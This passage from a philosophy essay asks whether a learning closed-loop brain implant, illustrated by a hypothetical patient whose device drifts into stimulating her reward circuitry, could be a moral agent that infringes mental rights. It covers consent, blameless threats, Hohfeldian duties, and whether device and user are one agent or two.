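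*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest real case to patient X, a woman with severe depression. The researchers spent ten days testing sites in her brain with temporary electrodes. They used machine learning to find a pattern of activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, that accompanied her worst symptoms. They then implanted an RNS device and programmed it to respond to this pattern with six seconds of stimulation at another site, up to about 300 times a day.

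Her depression improved quickly, although a single case can't show how well the treatment works in general. Machine learning helped people choose the rule, but the implant didn't revise it. The implant also couldn't have switched to stimulating another circuit, as X's does, because an implant can stimulate only near its electrodes. For X's story to happen, surgeons would have to place electrodes where they could affect the reward circuitry, and engineers would have to let the controller choose among them. A careful team would probably decide against at least one of these.

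Gupta and colleagues designed their bandit controller to learn while stimulating, but they tested it only in a computer model. In the brain stimulation trials in people, either the learning took place in set-up sessions or the rule stayed fixed during use.

### Two invented controllers

A pair of very simple controllers shows what would have to change.

Controller A works like dual-threshold stimulation. It raises the current by 0.1 mA when the signal is above 1.5 and lowers it by 0.1 mA when the signal is below 1.0. Otherwise, it leaves the current unchanged. It keeps the current between 1.5 and 3.0 mA.

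Suppose the current is 2.0 mA and the next four readings are 1.7, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.9. The current rises to 2.1 mA and then 2.2 mA, stays there for one reading, and returns to 2.1 mA. If the patient goes for a walk and movement noise keeps the reading at 1.7, A will keep raising the current until it reaches 3.0 mA, and it will do the same on every later walk.

Controller B chooses between a low and a high current. It stores an estimate of how well each one works, uses the one with the higher estimate and then moves that estimate halfway towards the result:

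new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (result − old estimate)

At first the estimates are 0.6 for low and 0.5 for high, so B chooses low. Suppose the result is only 0.2. The estimate for low becomes

0.6 + ½ × (0.2 − 0.6) = 0.4

which is less than 0.5, so next time B chooses high. If high then gives a result of 0.1, its estimate falls to 0.3 and B goes back to low.

| | Before | After low gives 0.2 | After high gives 0.1 |
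| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate for low | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Estimate for high | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B's next choice | Low | High | Low |

A constantly changes its current but always follows the same rule. Given the same signal and the same present current, it will do the same thing next year. B started with the rule "use low" and replaced it with "use high" because of what happened when it used low. Under the ordinary description of the two devices, only B is adaptable.

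As with Menace's open matchboxes, though, B's rule doesn't change if one counts its two estimates as part of its state. B then has one permanent rule, which is to use whichever current has the higher estimate and move that estimate halfway to the result.

A device with a fixed rule can also appear to change it. Someone who can see A's signal but not its present current will find that a reading of 1.7 produces 2.1 mA on one occasion and 2.4 mA on another, and may conclude that A is changing its rule.

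A functionalist can still reply that only B records how well its options have worked and uses that record to choose between them. But this takes only two numbers and a line of arithmetic, and it is hard to believe that adding them to a device could turn a misfortune into a wrong. Anyone who thinks a learning implant can do wrong presumably has in mind a controller that learns far more, and should say how much more it would have to learn.

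B might not even be safer than A. If it evaluates its results using the same noisy signal, a long walk could lead it to rate an effective current as ineffective. A doctor looking for the cause would then have to examine B's history as well as its settings.

### How much of the claim is about future devices

The table shows whether the devices meet the functionalists' three criteria and two more demanding ones. "Autonomous" has its engineering sense, and a "goal of its own" is one that matters to the device's survival.

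| Device | Where people have used it | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Goal of its own | Moral concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNS seizure implant | Daily life | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Adaptive deep brain stimulator (like A) | Daily life | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| iLet insulin pump | Daily life | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Implanted defibrillator | Daily life | Yes | Yes | Only slightly, with features such as Smart Mode | No | No |
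| Sarikhani and colleagues' search algorithm | Set-up sessions, 15 patients | Yes | Partly, under supervision | Yes, during the session | No | No |
| Gao and colleagues' trained controllers | Clinic visits, four patients | Yes | Yes, under supervision | Not during use | No | No |
| Gupta and colleagues' bandit (like B) | Computer model only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Patient X's implant | Imaginary | Yes | Yes | Yes | None described | None described |

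For brain implants, the argument for minimal moral agency is almost entirely about devices that are not yet in use. Neither of the approved brain stimulators in the table changes its own rule, and the experimental systems that learned from patients did so before or between periods of normal use. If the argument covers all closed-loop devices, the iLet is already a real example, but it raises questions about rights over the body more than mental rights. No device in the table has a goal of its own or any moral concepts, so more learning of the same kind would not satisfy the critics who require these.

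Learning brain implants may well arrive soon. Doctors and patients would gain a lot from a controller that reset its own thresholds and saved them several visits. The law also allows for such devices. Since 2022, US regulators have had explicit authority to approve a plan for later changes together with the device itself, and their 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices covers changes that software makes automatically. But the manufacturer has to describe in advance what may change and how it will test the changes. An implant that adjusted its thresholds within limits could fit such a plan. An implant like patient X's, which can move from her mood circuits to her reward circuits, would be much harder to get approved.

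## Whether something that cannot be responsible can infringe a right

Regulators may never approve an implant like patient X's, but her case tests whether a minimal moral agent can infringe someone's rights, which is the part of the argument that matters most to patients. If it couldn't, calling an implant a minimal moral agent would make little difference. Tesink and colleagues say it could, because they think infringing a right requires less than being responsible does. They cite Behdadi and Munthe for this premise and don't defend it at length.

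### Rights over the mind

Mental rights go by several names, including the right to mental integrity, the right against mental interference, the right to mental self-determination and the right to freedom of thought. Their definitions differ, but Tesink and colleagues think that anyone who significantly changes a person's mental states by physically altering her brain without her consent would plausibly infringe at least one of them. They regard this as a distinct kind of wrong, which can be a reason to stop the interference before anyone knows who is to blame.

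Some of these rights already exist in law. In *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation*, Ligthart, Kooijmans and colleagues apply the European Convention on Human Rights to devices that a state might offer to convicted offenders. The Convention protects freedom of thought absolutely, but the European Court of Human Rights has limited this protection to views with "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion, and importance", and an artificially good mood may not qualify. The right to respect for private life is more likely to apply, since it covers bodily and psychological integrity. The Convention binds states, so it doesn't settle whether a device could infringe a right.

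In *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges*, Rainey (2023) doubts that a right to mental integrity gives other people any duties. Telling someone a fact changes her mind, and nobody has a general legal duty to keep other people from being misled. That is a good reason not to define the right as protection against all influence. It is much less of a problem for a narrow right against physical interference with the brain, which Rainey thinks existing rights over the body already cover.

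### What patient X agreed to

Before the operation, X's doctors told her that the implant used a self-learning algorithm that could adjust the stimulation in real time, and that its adjustments might change over the months in response to brain activity associated with her depression. They also said it would steady her mood by acting on the serotonin-related parts of her nervous system, as her antidepressants had, but would tailor the effect to the state of her brain at each moment. She agreed on that basis.

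Tesink and colleagues argue that her consent didn't cover the implant's later switch to her reward circuits, so the switch, and the euphoria and impulsiveness it caused, could infringe her mental rights.

One could object that X already consented to what the device learned to do by agreeing to a device that learns. They answer with an example from surgery. A patient consents to the removal of an ovarian cyst. During the operation, the surgeon notices spots that might indicate a disease, though not a life-threatening one, and performs a second procedure without asking her. The surgeon has infringed her bodily rights, even though she agreed to be operated on. Similarly, a stimulation pattern that the implant arrives at by itself may be a new intervention that needs new consent. Otherwise, X's original consent would have given the implant "carte blanche", which medical ethics generally doesn't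 accept.

Consent does have limits, but the surgeon example doesn't help show that the implant is an agent. The surgeon acted wrongly because she could have stopped and asked, whereas X's implant is not aware that there is anything to ask about.

Consent to a drug has limits too. Some Parkinson's drugs that act on dopamine receptors can cause compulsive gambling. A patient who takes such a drug after her doctor warns her about this has accepted the risk. If the doctor knows about the risk and says nothing, she hasn't accepted it, and she has a complaint against the doctor. We can explain this difference without treating the drug as an agent.

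The scope of X's consent also depends on what her doctors told her. They said that the stimulation might change, but they described a treatment that worked through serotonin. If they had warned her that the implant might switch to stimulating her reward circuits, it would be much harder to say that it went beyond her consent. Her later approval wouldn't count for much, because someone in an artificial euphoria may well say that she is delighted.

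### Designer, doctor or device

If the stimulation infringed X's rights, someone or something must have infringed them. Tesink and colleagues first consider the designer, who wrote the algorithm but has less and less control over its decisions as the algorithm takes in new data. They therefore think the designer is probably not involved enough to be the infringer.

They also think the doctor is probably not the infringer, which leaves the device. She implanted it and switched it on, but she doesn't decide when or how it stimulates, and she may find out about a mental effect only after it has happened. Being able to switch it off doesn't make her the infringer either, just as a nurse who could stop a surgeon from carrying out an unauthorised procedure is not the person carrying it out.

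The problem with this reasoning is that control and knowledge are the usual conditions for responsibility, which Tesink and colleagues insist is separate from infringing a right. If they are right, the doctor's ignorance and lack of control are reasons not to blame her, but they don't show that she didn't infringe X's rights. A guest who leaves with your coat by mistake doesn't know that it is yours, but still infringes your right to it.

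They could reply that the guest at least takes the coat herself, while the doctor doesn't do the stimulating. But people often act through a device and after a delay, as soldiers do when they lay a mine. X's implant differs in that no person chose the pattern of stimulation, which is again a point about control.

They also give a practical reason to ask whether the device is the infringer. Being complicit means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Suppose the doctor learns of X's euphoria and leaves the implant running. She can be complicit only if something else is infringing X's rights, so if the implant isn't a separate moral agent, she is not complicit.

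Tesink and colleagues acknowledge that the doctor might still be responsible for negligence or failing to act, and this seems to be enough. A nurse who notices that a drip is delivering the wrong dose and walks away has wronged the patient, but it would be odd to call her complicit with the drip. The doctor who knowingly leaves X's implant on is in the same position.

### Blameless threats

Philosophers who write about self-defence have argued for decades about whether someone can violate a right without being responsible. Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, compares three cases:

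- A driver who hates you chases you around a meadow in a truck, trying to run you over.
- Another driver does the same, but only because a villain has injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane.
- A villain pushes a man off a cliff above the deck where you are sunbathing. If he lands on you, he will survive and you will not.

In each case you can save yourself only by killing the person who endangers you. Thomson thinks that you may do so in all three, and she gives the same explanation each time:

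1. You have a right that he not kill you.
2. If he kills you, he will violate that right.
3. He will kill you unless you kill him.
4. So he lacks a right that you not kill him.

The drugged driver is not at fault, and the falling man isn't doing anything. Thomson accepts the consequence that "agency is no more required for violating a right than fault is".

If she is right, Tesink and colleagues' premise is true but much weaker than it needed to be. X's implant could infringe X's rights without being an agent of any kind, and whether the implant learned would no longer matter.

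Most critics think Thomson goes too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) reports an objection from Michael Otsuka and several others that, on her view, a falling stone would violate rights too, since a stone has no more right to kill you than the falling man does.

Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, defends a 1994 argument that the falling man is morally no different from a bystander. If a runaway trolley is about to hit you and you can stop it only with a grenade that would also kill an innocent person lying beside the track, you may not throw the grenade. Otsuka thinks it can't matter if that person is trapped inside the trolley instead. It then shouldn't matter if there is no trolley and the person's own body is hurtling towards you.

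Otsuka contrasts the falling man with a foreign dignitary who tries to shoot you because someone has projected a realistic image of a pistol onto your hand. The dignitary isn't to blame, but she is sane, controls what she does and knows that her shot would probably kill you. She is therefore responsible for the threat, and you may defend yourself against her.

Many people find it hard to accept that you must let the falling man kill you. But one can disagree with Otsuka about that and still doubt that the man would violate your right. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, sets out the reason. For you to have a right is for others to be under a moral constraint, and nothing can constrain a falling boulder or a charging tiger in that way. On this argument, moral constraints apply to people only when they are exercising responsible agency, which the falling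 man is not. (McMahan says "infringe" when the act is justified and "violate" when it isn't, but the argument applies equally to both.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a reply to the objection about stones and credits the reply to Frances Kamm. One could limit Thomson's view to moral agents, so that the falling man can violate a right but a stone can't. People sometimes fail in a duty without doing anything. If you promise to meet a friend for lunch and forget, you have broken your promise, even though forgetting wasn't an action or within your control.

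### Where a learning device belongs

*Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003), a Crooked Timber blog post about one of Otsuka's books, explains that an "innocent threat" is someone who endangers you only as a physical object. An implant that overheated and burned the surrounding tissue would endanger X in that way. But X became euphoric because of the setting her implant selected, and it would have selected a different one if its past results had been different. In this important respect, the implant is less like a stone and more like the drugged driver, who turns the wheel when you try to dodge.

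The driver, though, is an ordinary person who has a duty not to run people over and normally understands it. The falling man has and understands a similar duty. Thomson mentions Kamm's point that if the man could change direction as he fell, he would have to steer away from you, even if this did him some harm. He would know why he ought to steer but is unable to, whereas the implant can steer, in a sense, but has never been able to recognise a reason to.

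A baby is a closer comparison. Suppose X has an ordinary open-loop stimulator, and her baby gets hold of the remote control and presses a button that makes her euphoric. She laughs, the baby likes this, and he presses it again. He acted without being told to and learned from the result, yet few people would say that he infringed his mother's rights.

| Case | Selects what it does | Understands duties in normal circumstances | At fault |
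| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver who hates you | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drugged driver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Falling man | No | Yes | No |
| Baby with the remote control | Yes | No | No |
| X's implant | Yes | No | No |
| Falling stone | No | No | No |

*Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion* provides a useful term for what the baby does, "non-autonomous intrusion". An intrusion is a failure to satisfy the conditions that a right sets, without the right-holder's permission. If it doesn't result from a sufficiently autonomous choice, it is non-autonomous, and neither just nor unjust. The paper's own example is an infant's behaviour. If the term extends to devices, X's implant intruded on her mind without wronging her, but her doctors would still have a good reason to stop it.

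The view that the baby and the implant do infringe rights raises a problem about predators. Ebert and Machan (2012), in *Innocent Threats and the Moral Problem of Carnivorous Animals*, consider a theory on which animals have rights and beings that aren't moral agents can violate them. A lion would then violate the rights of the gazelle it kills, and people ought to regulate predation. They find it more plausible to reject the concept of rights that leads to this conclusion.

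Thomson's main reason for her view also doesn't apply to devices. She has to explain why you may kill the falling man, who normally has a right to life, and she says it is because he is about to violate your right. Nobody thinks an implant has a right to stay switched on. X may have hers turned off because she no longer wants it, whether or not it has infringed a right.

### Rights and duties

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld showed that people use the word "right" for several different relations. Rainey explains his analysis, in which each relation has a counterpart on the other side. Two of the pairs matter here:

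- A has a **claim** that B not do something if and only if B has a **duty** to A not to do it.
- B has a **privilege** of doing something if and only if A has **no claim** that B not do it.

A right against mental interference, as Tesink and colleagues use the idea, is a claim. So if X has a right against her implant that it not make her euphoric, the implant has a duty to X not to make her euphoric. The right and the duty are the same relation described from two sides, so X can have this right only if the implant is the kind of thing that can have duties.

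Thomson relies on the same analysis. She takes "the drugged driver has no right to kill you" to mean that he lacks the privilege of killing you, so you have a claim against him and he has a duty not to kill you. This inference works for a driver but not for a stone. A stone has no right to fall on you only in the sense that nothing entitles it to, and this doesn't give it a duty to stay where it is. Rainey notes that Hohfeld's relations hold between at least two actors. "The implant had no right to make X euphoric" may be true only in the sense that applies to the stone, which does not imply that the implant had a duty.

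The best functionalist answer is that something can have a duty without understanding it. On this view, a duty is a standard that behaviour can meet or fail to meet, and it binds anything it can influence. No standard can influence a stone, but engineers can lower a learning controller's score whenever it causes an effect outside the patient's consent. The controller will then learn to avoid settings that cause such effects, including some that nobody had thought to forbid. The functionalist can add that the person who forgot about lunch wasn't thinking of a duty either.

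Unlike Thomson's view, this answer explains why learning might matter. But the person who forgot lunch had understood the promise when making it. Also, engineers turn the standard into a score, so the standard influences them, while the controller only follows the score.

"The implant ought not to make X euphoric" therefore seems to mean much the same as "the people in charge of the implant ought to make sure that it doesn't". Similarly, saying that a car's brakes ought to work does not imply that the brakes owe the driver anything.

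A functionalist might instead give up Hohfeld's analysis and say that a right protects a boundary, whether or not anyone has a duty to respect it. But then lightning could infringe X's right by causing a seizure, and the functionalist would not need to show that X's implant was a moral agent.

None of this refutes the premise that infringing a right requires less than responsibility. Lennie, in Semler's example, has some idea that killing is wrong, so he can have a duty not to kill, and he plausibly infringes the rights of the person he kills even if he isn't fully responsible. The premise may well be true of him, but it doesn't follow that something with no idea of right and wrong can infringe a right.

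### A right against the people who deployed it

If X has no right against the implant, she may still have one against the people who put it there. Tesink and colleagues themselves suggest how. They say consent usually authorises specific interventions within limits, so X authorised her doctor to use the device within those limits, and the doctor delegated the stimulation to it. X could then have a right against her doctor, and perhaps the manufacturer, that no device they put in her head will alter her mind in ways she hasn't agreed to. When the implant made her euphoric, they failed in their duty to her, though perhaps blamelessly, like the friend who forgot about lunch.

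McMahan describes a careful driver who keeps her car in good repair, but freak circumstances send it out of control towards a pedestrian. She isn't to blame, and she isn't controlling the car at that moment, but McMahan holds her responsible for the threat because she chose to drive knowing there was a tiny risk of this. Nobody claims that the car infringes the pedestrian's rights just because no one was steering it. X's doctor and the manufacturer also chose to set something going that they knew might behave unexpectedly.

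The comparison is imperfect because the driver was pursuing her own ends, whereas the doctor was trying to help X, who had accepted some of the risk. The philosopher Jonathan Quong also disagrees with McMahan about the driver. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that careful driving is a justified practice despite its risks, so pedestrians have no right that others refrain from it. If the careful use of learning implants is justified too, perhaps X's doctor didn't infringe any of her rights.

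Someone who believes that devices can infringe rights might cite this case as support, since the people did nothing that X had a right against, yet something altered her mind without her consent. But the pedestrian is in the same position on Quong's view, and it wouldn't help her to say that the car had wronged her. Thomson points out in *Causality and Rights* that nobody believes that causing a harm is enough to infringe a right. Unlike the pedestrian, X can also appeal to what her doctors told her the treatment would do, and to the fact that she agreed only to that treatment.

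The case is harder if the doctor has died and the manufacturer has closed before the implant changes its behaviour. It sounds strange to say that they are infringing X's rights now, but less strange to say that they owed her an implant that would stay within the agreed limits and turn out not to have given her one. People can fail in duties that concern what happens after their deaths, as a soldier does who lays a mine that later kills a child. If the implant had formed by accident, with no maker, X would have no such complaint, but then her euphoria really would be like a seizure set off by lightning.

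X would also keep her right against the people who put the implant in her even if it had become part of her own agency, because it would still have altered her mind in a way she never agreed to.

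## Whether the device is a separate agent from its user

When a woman waves at someone she knows, seeing him normally starts a chain of brain activity that leads her to form the intention to wave, and this intention moves her arm. Tesink and colleagues imagine a closed-loop implant that produces the same intention by stimulating her motor cortex, without the earlier part of the chain. Her arm then goes up in the usual way. She has waved, and if the implant can act at all, it has acted too.

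They consider three ways of counting the agents in such cases: the implant and the user are two agents, they are one, or they are sometimes one and sometimes two. All three assume that the implant has some kind of agency. Someone who rejects this assumption can instead hold that the woman is the only agent and that the implant isn't part of her but affects her from outside, as a drug would. Barandiaran and colleagues' approach leads to this view because the implant doesn't mark itself off from its surroundings as a living cell does.

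### Two agents

On the two-agent view, the implant selects a stimulation that changes the user's mental states, and she then acts on those states. The implant influences her much as another person might. If the implant is a moral agent, it can therefore infringe patient X's mental rights when it makes her euphoric.

The view that the device is a separate agent seems most natural when the device acts against its user's wishes. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* describes a woman with closed-loop stimulation for depression who goes to a close friend's funeral and finds that she isn't really sad. Her implant has registered her grief as worsening depression and counteracted it "against the will" of its user.

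But conflict doesn't show that there are two agents. Some people without implants feel numb at funerals, and a nervous speaker's heart races against her will. A better reason to treat the implant as separate is that its goal comes from outside the woman. Its manufacturer could use a software update to replace the score it optimises, whatever she cared about.

### One agent

An implant that helps produce many of a person's thoughts and desires plays a role somewhat like that of her visual cortex, which also supplies much of what she acts on. It may become impossible to tell which processes are hers and which are the implant's. Tesink and colleagues suggest that one might then treat the implant as part of her agency.

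The philosopher Walter Glannon argues that sharing control with a device is "not fundamentally different" from sharing it with the unconscious processes of a normal brain. When someone trips, her body starts to correct her balance before she has thought about it, and nobody thinks another agent caught her. But according to *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, Glannon also questions whether an action that a device produces mostly or entirely by itself is really the person's.

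Tesink and colleagues raise a similar objection. On the standard theory, an action must come from the agent's own mental states. If the wave began with a "belief" or "intention" of the implant, perhaps it isn't the woman's action. They think defenders of the one-agent view may have to say that the implant is part of her mind, so its states count as hers.

Some philosophers think that minds can extend into devices. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with an example from Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto, who has dementia, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. Their "parity principle" is that a process we would count as mental if it happened in the head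 should count as mental wherever it happens.

X's implant is a weaker candidate for being part of its user's mind than Otto's notebook. Otto knows what is written in his notebook and can cross out the address if the museum moves, while X can't consult or correct the values stored in her implant. People can't consult most of what happens in their brains either, which is a reason to count the implant as part of the machinery that regulates X's mood. It isn't a reason to count the implant's "beliefs" and "intentions" as hers, which the answer to the objection requires.

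Defenders of the one-agent view may not need that answer, because the woman does form an intention of her own. If a friend had nudged her and said "wave", the wave would still have been her action. But this reply doesn't support the claim that she and the implant are one agent, because the friend is obviously someone else.

### When there is no other

If X and her implant are one agent, she has no right against it. Tesink and colleagues compare her euphoria to a memory that comes to mind unbidden. One part of her may have interfered with another, but rights against mental interference normally hold only against other people or agents. They add that even if someone can have rights against herself, she plausibly waives them by doing the act that would violate them. The waiver argument doesn't fit X well, since she did nothing that looks like giving permission. The argument that her right lapses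 therefore depends on there being no other agent to hold it against.

This has the strange consequence that her protection against an implant would shrink as its influence over her grew. An implant that changed her mood once a month would be separate from her and could wrong her, but one that shaped most of what she thought and wanted might be part of her and therefore unable to wrong her.

Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, tries to avoid this by giving the right two layers. The first protects the biological person from harmful influences that bypass her reasoning, including those of a device that has become part of her mind. The second protects such a device from outside tampering. The first layer has priority because the device matters morally only through its connection to the person. On this proposal, a hacker who altered X's implant could violate her right, but the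 right would also protect her if the implant itself began to manipulate her.

The proposal gives sensible results, but it doesn't identify who has the duty that corresponds to the first layer. If the implant has that duty, it is a second agent, which contradicts the one-agent view. If the doctors and manufacturer have it, X's right is against them, and she has that right whether or not the implant is a separate agent.

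### Sometimes one and sometimes two

On the hybrid view, the user and the implant are separate agents that sometimes act together as one. Tesink and colleagues connect this view with relational agency, an idea that Sara Goering and colleagues have applied to brain devices. People often need others to recognise their intentions and help carry them out. For example, a friend may help a woman with slurred speech order a meal, and this help makes her more of an agent. Goering and colleagues suggest that people might come to think of a neural device as a similar kind of helper.

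Morar and Skorburg (2017), in *Relational Agency*, are sympathetic but think the comparison with friends also reveals a risk. If friends and devices can strengthen someone's agency, it is because her agency is open to outside influence, so they can also undermine it. Morar and Skorburg are most concerned about changes to a person's moral character, citing experiments in which people judged that such changes disrupt identity more than changes in memories or preferences do.

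Relational agency makes it easier to see how an implant could help someone act, but not how the two could become one agent. Philosophers usually explain joint action in terms of joint intentions. If two people carry a sofa upstairs together, each intends that they carry it and knows that the other does too. Tesink and colleagues point out that a user is unlikely to know what her implant "intends", because she can't follow its computations. Even if the implant's constant tracking of her brain counted as awareness of her intentions, the awareness would not be mutual.

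A defender could drop the requirement of mutual knowledge, because a rider and a horse seem to jump a fence together although neither knows much about the other's plans. But the rider and the horse remain two agents, so the example supports cooperation rather than a merger.

The hybrid view also needs a way to tell when X and her implant are acting as one. Asking whether the implant is doing what she agreed to does not provide one, because we can ask that without deciding how many agents there are. Suppose we say that the two act as one when the implant steadies her mood and she gets on with her day, and that they act separately when it makes her euphoric. Her right would then apply in just the cases where she seems to need it, but we would only have sorted the cases by what she agreed to.

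| View | What X's implant is | Could it infringe her rights? | Could her doctor be complicit in its wrongdoing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents | A separate moral agent | Yes | Yes |
| One agent | Part of X | No | No |
| Hybrid | Sometimes separate, sometimes part of a joint agent | Only when it acts separately | Only when it acts separately |
| X is the only agent | An outside cause | No | No |

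In every row, the doctor could still wrong X herself.

Whether X and her device count as one agent or two also affects what she is responsible for. Suppose she gives away her savings while euphoric. On the one-agent view, the impulse was as much hers as any other. *An Anticipatory Approach to Ethico-Legal Implications of Future Neurotechnology* describes the more lenient idea that sharing control with a device may make a person less responsible. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* (2021) reports a German survey with strong support for holding users responsible for what they do through brain-computer interfaces, but says that users themselves tend to deny responsibility when things go wrong.

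### What users say

Agency is the capacity to act, and a sense of agency is the feeling of being the one who causes an action. A person can have one without the other. Tesink and colleagues give the example of a woman with Parkinson's disease whose implant lets her move more freely, although she feels alienated from it. She has gained agency but lost some of her sense of it. Conversely, users of brain-computer interfaces sometimes believe that they caused something when they didn't.

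For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen people who received an experimental implant that warned of seizures. The implant learned each person's patterns of brain activity and sent its predictions to a handheld display, but it didn't stimulate the brain. Four of the six said it gave them more confidence or control, and one of these, Patient 6, said of the device, "it was me, it became me". A fifth mostly ignored it. The sixth, Patient 3, found it "always beeping and always red", felt she had no control, and became depressed.

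If these feelings determined whether a device is separate from its user, the same kind of device would have been part of Patient 6 and separate from Patient 3, even though it did the same job for both. Gilbert and colleagues say that first-person accounts can't show how accurate such feelings are.

Cassinadri distinguishes more carefully between extending a person's mind and extending her self. He compares Patient 3 with Rita Leggett, who was in the same trial and came to regard her implant as part of herself. Both women's devices were close to the brain, interacted with it continuously and played a significant role in their mental lives. Tesink and colleagues had treated these three features as enough for a person's right to mental integrity to cover a device. Cassinadri thinks the device must also extend the person's self, which requires her to experience it as part of herself and be able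 to judge whether it serves her aims.

Leggett later had to have her implant removed against her wishes. Zhao and Lin (2026) report in *Consent in flux* that she described this as losing a part of herself that could never be replaced. They argue that a patient's agreement to removal, given before she has lived with an implant, shouldn't automatically settle whether doctors may take it out. Her loss is a good reason to take that proposal seriously, but her description of it doesn't by itself show that the implant was part of her rather than a separate agent. Widows and widowers say much the same about their spouses, who were certainly separate agents.

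*Closed-Loop Neuromodulation and Self-Perception in Clinical Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy* describes a study of 12 people with the RNS System, an implant that stimulates the brain. Researchers observed clinic visits and interviewed the patients and their caregivers, who generally did not think the implant had changed the patients' personalities or how they saw themselves. However, Medical Xpress' *Epilepsy brain implant does not transform patients' sense of self* (2021) notes that this implant lacks many functions planned for future devices, such as deliberately altering behaviour to treat psychiatric disorders.

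Stimulation for depression may blur the boundary between user and device more. Morar and Skorburg quote one user who felt "I'm me without depression" and another who had begun to wonder "what's me and what's the depression, and what's the stimulator".

There is little evidence of this kind. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, covers 77 publications, of which only 10 were interview studies and 2 presented quantitative data. Nobody in the studies above had a learning implant like X's.

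### Does it matter that the device is in the brain?

An insulin pump that delivers too much insulin can also affect how someone thinks and feels. Racine and colleagues argue against focusing on brain devices partly by appealing to relational agency, which they think Goering and colleagues apply inconsistently. They argue that if a person's agency depends partly on her friends and tools, the skull can't be the boundary that matters. They also see a practical lesson for designers, who can choose between a fully automatic pump and one that accepts some input from its user.

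This is a good objection to treating brain implants as special because of where they are. Otto's notebook is outside his head too. What a device changes may matter more. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* quotes a researcher who imagines a patient saying that a tremor "doesn't represent me", but who considers mood, anxiety and energy closer to a person's "core sense of being". By this standard, an implant that only stops seizures has more in common with an insulin pump than with X's implant.

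The pump also shows how easily the parity principle can mislead. A pancreas doesn't form intentions, so doing its job doesn't make the pump part of the wearer's agency, even if one might count the pump as part of her body for that reason. An implant could likewise take over a job from part of the brain without becoming part of what the person thinks or wants.

### Three possible tests

One possible test is whether the implant's contribution to the user's mood can be causally separated from her own. An engineer can often check by comparing the implant's log with changes in her mood, or by switching the implant off for a while. In a tight feedback loop, however, the implant and the user keep changing each other, and asking how much of her mood comes from the implant may be like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Even a clear answer wouldn't settle whether they are separate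 agents. Neuroscientists can isolate the contribution of the visual cortex, though it is part of the person. Two people who write a song together are separate agents even if neither knows whose idea the chorus was.

Endorsement by the user is more promising, because it distinguishes Patient 3 from Patient 6. But people endorse many outside influences, such as a good teacher's, and disown some of their own cravings. An implant can also cause its user to endorse it. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* discusses a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became manic under stimulation. His doctors judged him mentally incompetent while the stimulator was on, so his approval of it then would have counted for little. Asking such a patient with the stimulator off is better, although X might then be too depressed to judge fairly.

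*Correcting the Brain?* argues that a system its user can't easily modify or switch off directly challenges her will and agency. But an off switch gives her power over the device without making it part of her, just as a lamp's switch does. In *The Lived Experiences of Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, a man called James lets his wife use his remote control, and this doesn't make the stimulator part of her. Many users don't want to exercise that power anyway. *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* reports interviews with 52 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and three and six months afterwards. Their sense of control over their lives rose, while their wish to control the stimulator fell.

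None of these tests is decisive, but in X's case they give the same result. Her doctors could trace the euphoria to a change in the stimulation, she never endorsed that change while she was able to judge it, and someone could switch the implant off without impairing her capacity to act. These are good reasons to deny that the implant is part of her agency, but they aren't reasons to think it has agency of its own, because the same would be true of a faulty insulin pump that made her confused.
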